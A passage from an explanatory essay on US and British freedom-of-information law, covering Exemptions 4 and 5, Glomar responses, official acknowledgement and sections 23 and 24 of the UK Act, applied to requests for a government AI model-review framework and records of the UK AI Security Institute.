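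The leading case is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). The retailer Sears wanted memos in which the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board had decided whether complaints about employers and unions should go before the board. The Supreme Court held that the board had to release memos rejecting a complaint, because they ended the matter and explained why. The board could withhold memos sending a complaint forward, because it had yet to decide those cases. The Court reasoned that the public has little need to read advice an agency may never follow, but a strong interest in the "working law" the agency applies.

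There is a good argument that the 31 July text is working law. A White House official said the framework had met its 1 August deadline, and OpenAI has since put GPT-6 Astra through a government review. Bot Mutiny's summary calls the executive order a draft but does not use that word for the framework. But Forlini reported that companies met on 4 August to review "the current draft". In a 2021 case about environmental opinions, the Supreme Court asked whether an agency treated a document as its final view, so officials' use of the seven-page text matters more than its label.

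If officials revised the text after the August meeting, the government could argue that the July version was only a draft, which would raise the question of where the final version is. The narrowed request covered the framework that an official had said was complete by 1 August, so it might not include a later text. Protect Democracy might then have to file a new request for the rules now in force.

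The companies' involvement weakens the claim too. Exemption 5 covers communications within or between agencies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to papers that Native American tribes had sent the Interior Department, because the tribes were arguing for their own interest in a larger share of scarce water. AI developers negotiating the terms of a review seem to be in much the same position. Officials' private notes about the companies' edits might be exempt, but a text the officials presented to the companies is much harder to describe as internal.

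ONCD's letter also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents as well as drafts. The administration used it again on 6 November to withhold a memo by Pam Bondi, then attorney general, on whether the president could accept a jet from Qatar. In Associated Press' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026), a White House official said that invoking it was standard for memos in which cabinet members advise the president. It is not clear that the framework is advice to anyone, since Trump ordered agencies to design it so that companies could use it.

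A closer precedent is a 2013 ruling by Ellen Huvelle, a federal district judge in Washington. She ordered the release of an unclassified directive on foreign development that President Obama had sent to agencies, and criticised the government for claiming it could govern by "secret law". Her ruling does not bind other judges, and it would help Protect Democracy much less if the framework is properly classified.

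Protect Democracy has to defeat every exemption that covers a passage to obtain it. On the public evidence, the Exemption 5 claim over the framework looks weak and Exemption 3 looks too narrow, so the outcome probably depends on whether the classification is valid. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by 6 November, and there appears to have been none since.

The trusted-partner messages raise a different issue, Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. ONCD explained that the names came from customer lists that AI companies had submitted in confidence. Companies have an interest in hiding their customers from competitors. But if a company submitted 40 names and officials approved 25, the names would be the company's information, while the decision to leave out 15 would be the government's. ONCD could publish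 the two totals without naming a customer, although officials would probably argue that the totals are confidential too.

### Refusing to say whether a record exists

ONCD withheld the records but admitted that it had them. American agencies can sometimes refuse to say whether records exist. That practice began with the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When journalists found out, the CIA tried to persuade editors not to publish. The reporter Harriet Phillippi asked for records of those efforts, and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

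In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the CIA had refused to confirm or deny that it held the requested records. The federal appeals court in Washington did not rule out such an answer, but it required the agency to justify it publicly in as much detail as possible before a judge considered secret evidence. Lawyers have since called this answer a Glomar response. It is lawful only where the existence or absence of records would itself reveal something an exemption protects. For example, if the CIA admitted to having a file on a particular foreign scientist, his government might wonder why the agency was interested in him.

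The possible replies to a request differ in how much they give away.

| Reply | What the person asking learns |
|---|---|
| "No records", under a special exclusion for certain FBI and informant files | Nothing, not even that the agency is hiding something |
| Glomar response | That the agency will not say whether it has records |
| "No number, no list" | That records exist, but not how many or what kind |
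| Vaughn index | How many records there are, with some description of each |
| Redacted copy | Whatever officials leave visible |

Only the special exclusion can keep a secret "deep" in Pozen's sense. After a Glomar response, people at least know that the agency does not want to answer a question, and they can challenge the refusal in court.

### When an admission counts

An agency loses the right to withhold information that the government has already officially acknowledged. The usual test comes from *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), which a historian brought over records about Jesús de Galíndez, a Basque exile and critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo who disappeared in New York in 1956. The person seeking the information must show that:

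1. it is as specific as what the government released before;
2. it matches what the government released before;
3. the earlier release was official and documented.

Suppose the government announces that the Model Testing Office, the hypothetical evaluator with 300 secret questions, tested one company's model in May. The office can no longer deny the May test. It can still withhold the score, because the government has not released it, and refuse to discuss a June test, because the announcement covered only the one in May. If a newspaper prints the May score from an anonymous source, the office can still withhold it, even if the newspaper is right.

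To overcome a Glomar response, a challenger need only show that the government has already acknowledged that the records exist. This helped the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *ACLU v. CIA* (2013). The group had asked for records about drone killings, and the CIA refused to say whether it had any. But President Obama, his counterterrorism adviser John Brennan and the CIA's director had all discussed drone strikes in public. Given those statements, the appeals court found it implausible that the CIA had no interest in the subject and therefore no documents about it.

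The court counted statements by the president and his adviser as acknowledgement, even though neither man worked for the CIA, because the agency answers to the president. A statement by an unrelated agency or a member of Congress generally would not count. The ruling required the CIA to describe its records in some form, but not to release them. The courts later allowed the agency to withhold almost all of them.

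A similar dispute is under way over the FBI's payments to social media companies. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA) requested records in 2023, and the bureau gave a Glomar response. According to the group's press release *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI's Stonewalling over Payments* (2026), the FBI had acknowledged for years that it reimbursed Twitter and others for the cost of answering legal demands. That acknowledgement should make it difficult for the bureau to deny having any payment records, but it would not confirm the group's suspicion that the bureau paid for censorship.

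### What the index concedes about the AI framework

A Glomar response would have been hard to defend, since the president had publicly ordered agencies to create the framework. But the order didn't show that they had finished it, and before October the public had only unnamed officials' word that they had. In the index, ONCD has now confirmed that it holds a seven-page text with a title and a date.

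The entries on trusted partners give an official description of 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have a model before its release. This supports the August report that the administration was requiring its own approval for partner lists. ONCD also disclosed that companies send it customer lists for this purpose. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were deciding who could use new models before they had finished the rules for doing so.

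None of this forces ONCD to disclose the framework's contents. The definition of a covered model that Axios obtained would fail the *Fitzgibbon* test, even if it was accurate, because it came from unnamed people. The unnamed official's remark about unclassified information would probably fail too, but Protect Democracy can still use it as evidence that the framework was unclassified in early August and ask the government to explain what changed.

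### How British law would treat AISI

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has two exemptions for security, one based on which body the information concerns and the other on the harm that disclosure would do. The Act has no general equivalent of American classification, so marking a document "secret" is not a reason to refuse a request.

Section 23 covers any information that comes from, or relates to, a body on a fixed list, which includes MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the special forces and the National Crime Agency. The exemption is absolute, so a department can refuse a request without showing that disclosure would cause harm or weighing the public interest. It covers even mundane information, such as a letter about GCHQ's car park. People cannot avoid the exemption by asking the intelligence agencies directly, because the Act gives no right to request information from them.

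Section 24 applies to everything else, but only where withholding the information is required to safeguard national security. A minister can certify this, and a tribunal can hear challenges to the certificate. The department must still decide whether the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Under Exemption 1 in the United States, by contrast, a judge who finds that officials classified a record properly does not consider whether the public would benefit from reading it.

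AISI was not on the section 23 list in 2025, and ministers have not announced any plan to add it. It is a directorate of DSIT, a government department, so the ordinary rules on information requests apply to it. If AISI had written seven pages on how companies submit models for testing, DSIT would need to justify withholding them under section 24 or another exemption, such as those for commercial interests and for policy still being formed. DSIT would also have to weigh the public interest under each of these exemptions. A requester who disagreed with its decision could appeal to the Information Commissioner, an independent official who can read the document and order its release.

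AISI's closeness to GCHQ reduces this openness considerably, because DSIT can withhold information covered by section 23 without weighing the public interest. The National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the security design of AISI's Zero Energy network, is part of GCHQ, so section 23 would cover its comments wherever AISI filed them. AISI's own biology questions would normally fall under section 24 unless a body listed in section 23 had supplied them. If AISI works more with the intelligence agencies, section 23 will cover more of its files.

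Both sections also let a department refuse to confirm or deny that it holds information. If DSIT cited section 23 only when GCHQ was involved, citing it would reveal GCHQ's involvement. In 2021 a British tribunal therefore allowed departments to cite the two sections as alternatives without saying which one applied. Someone who asked whether GCHQ had helped AISI with a particular test might get such an answer, even though AISI had already published the result.

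Adding AISI to the section 23 list would allow much more secrecy. DSIT, or any other department with papers about AISI, could then refuse to release a retired test question, a budget estimate or a developer's complaint without claiming that disclosure would cause harm.
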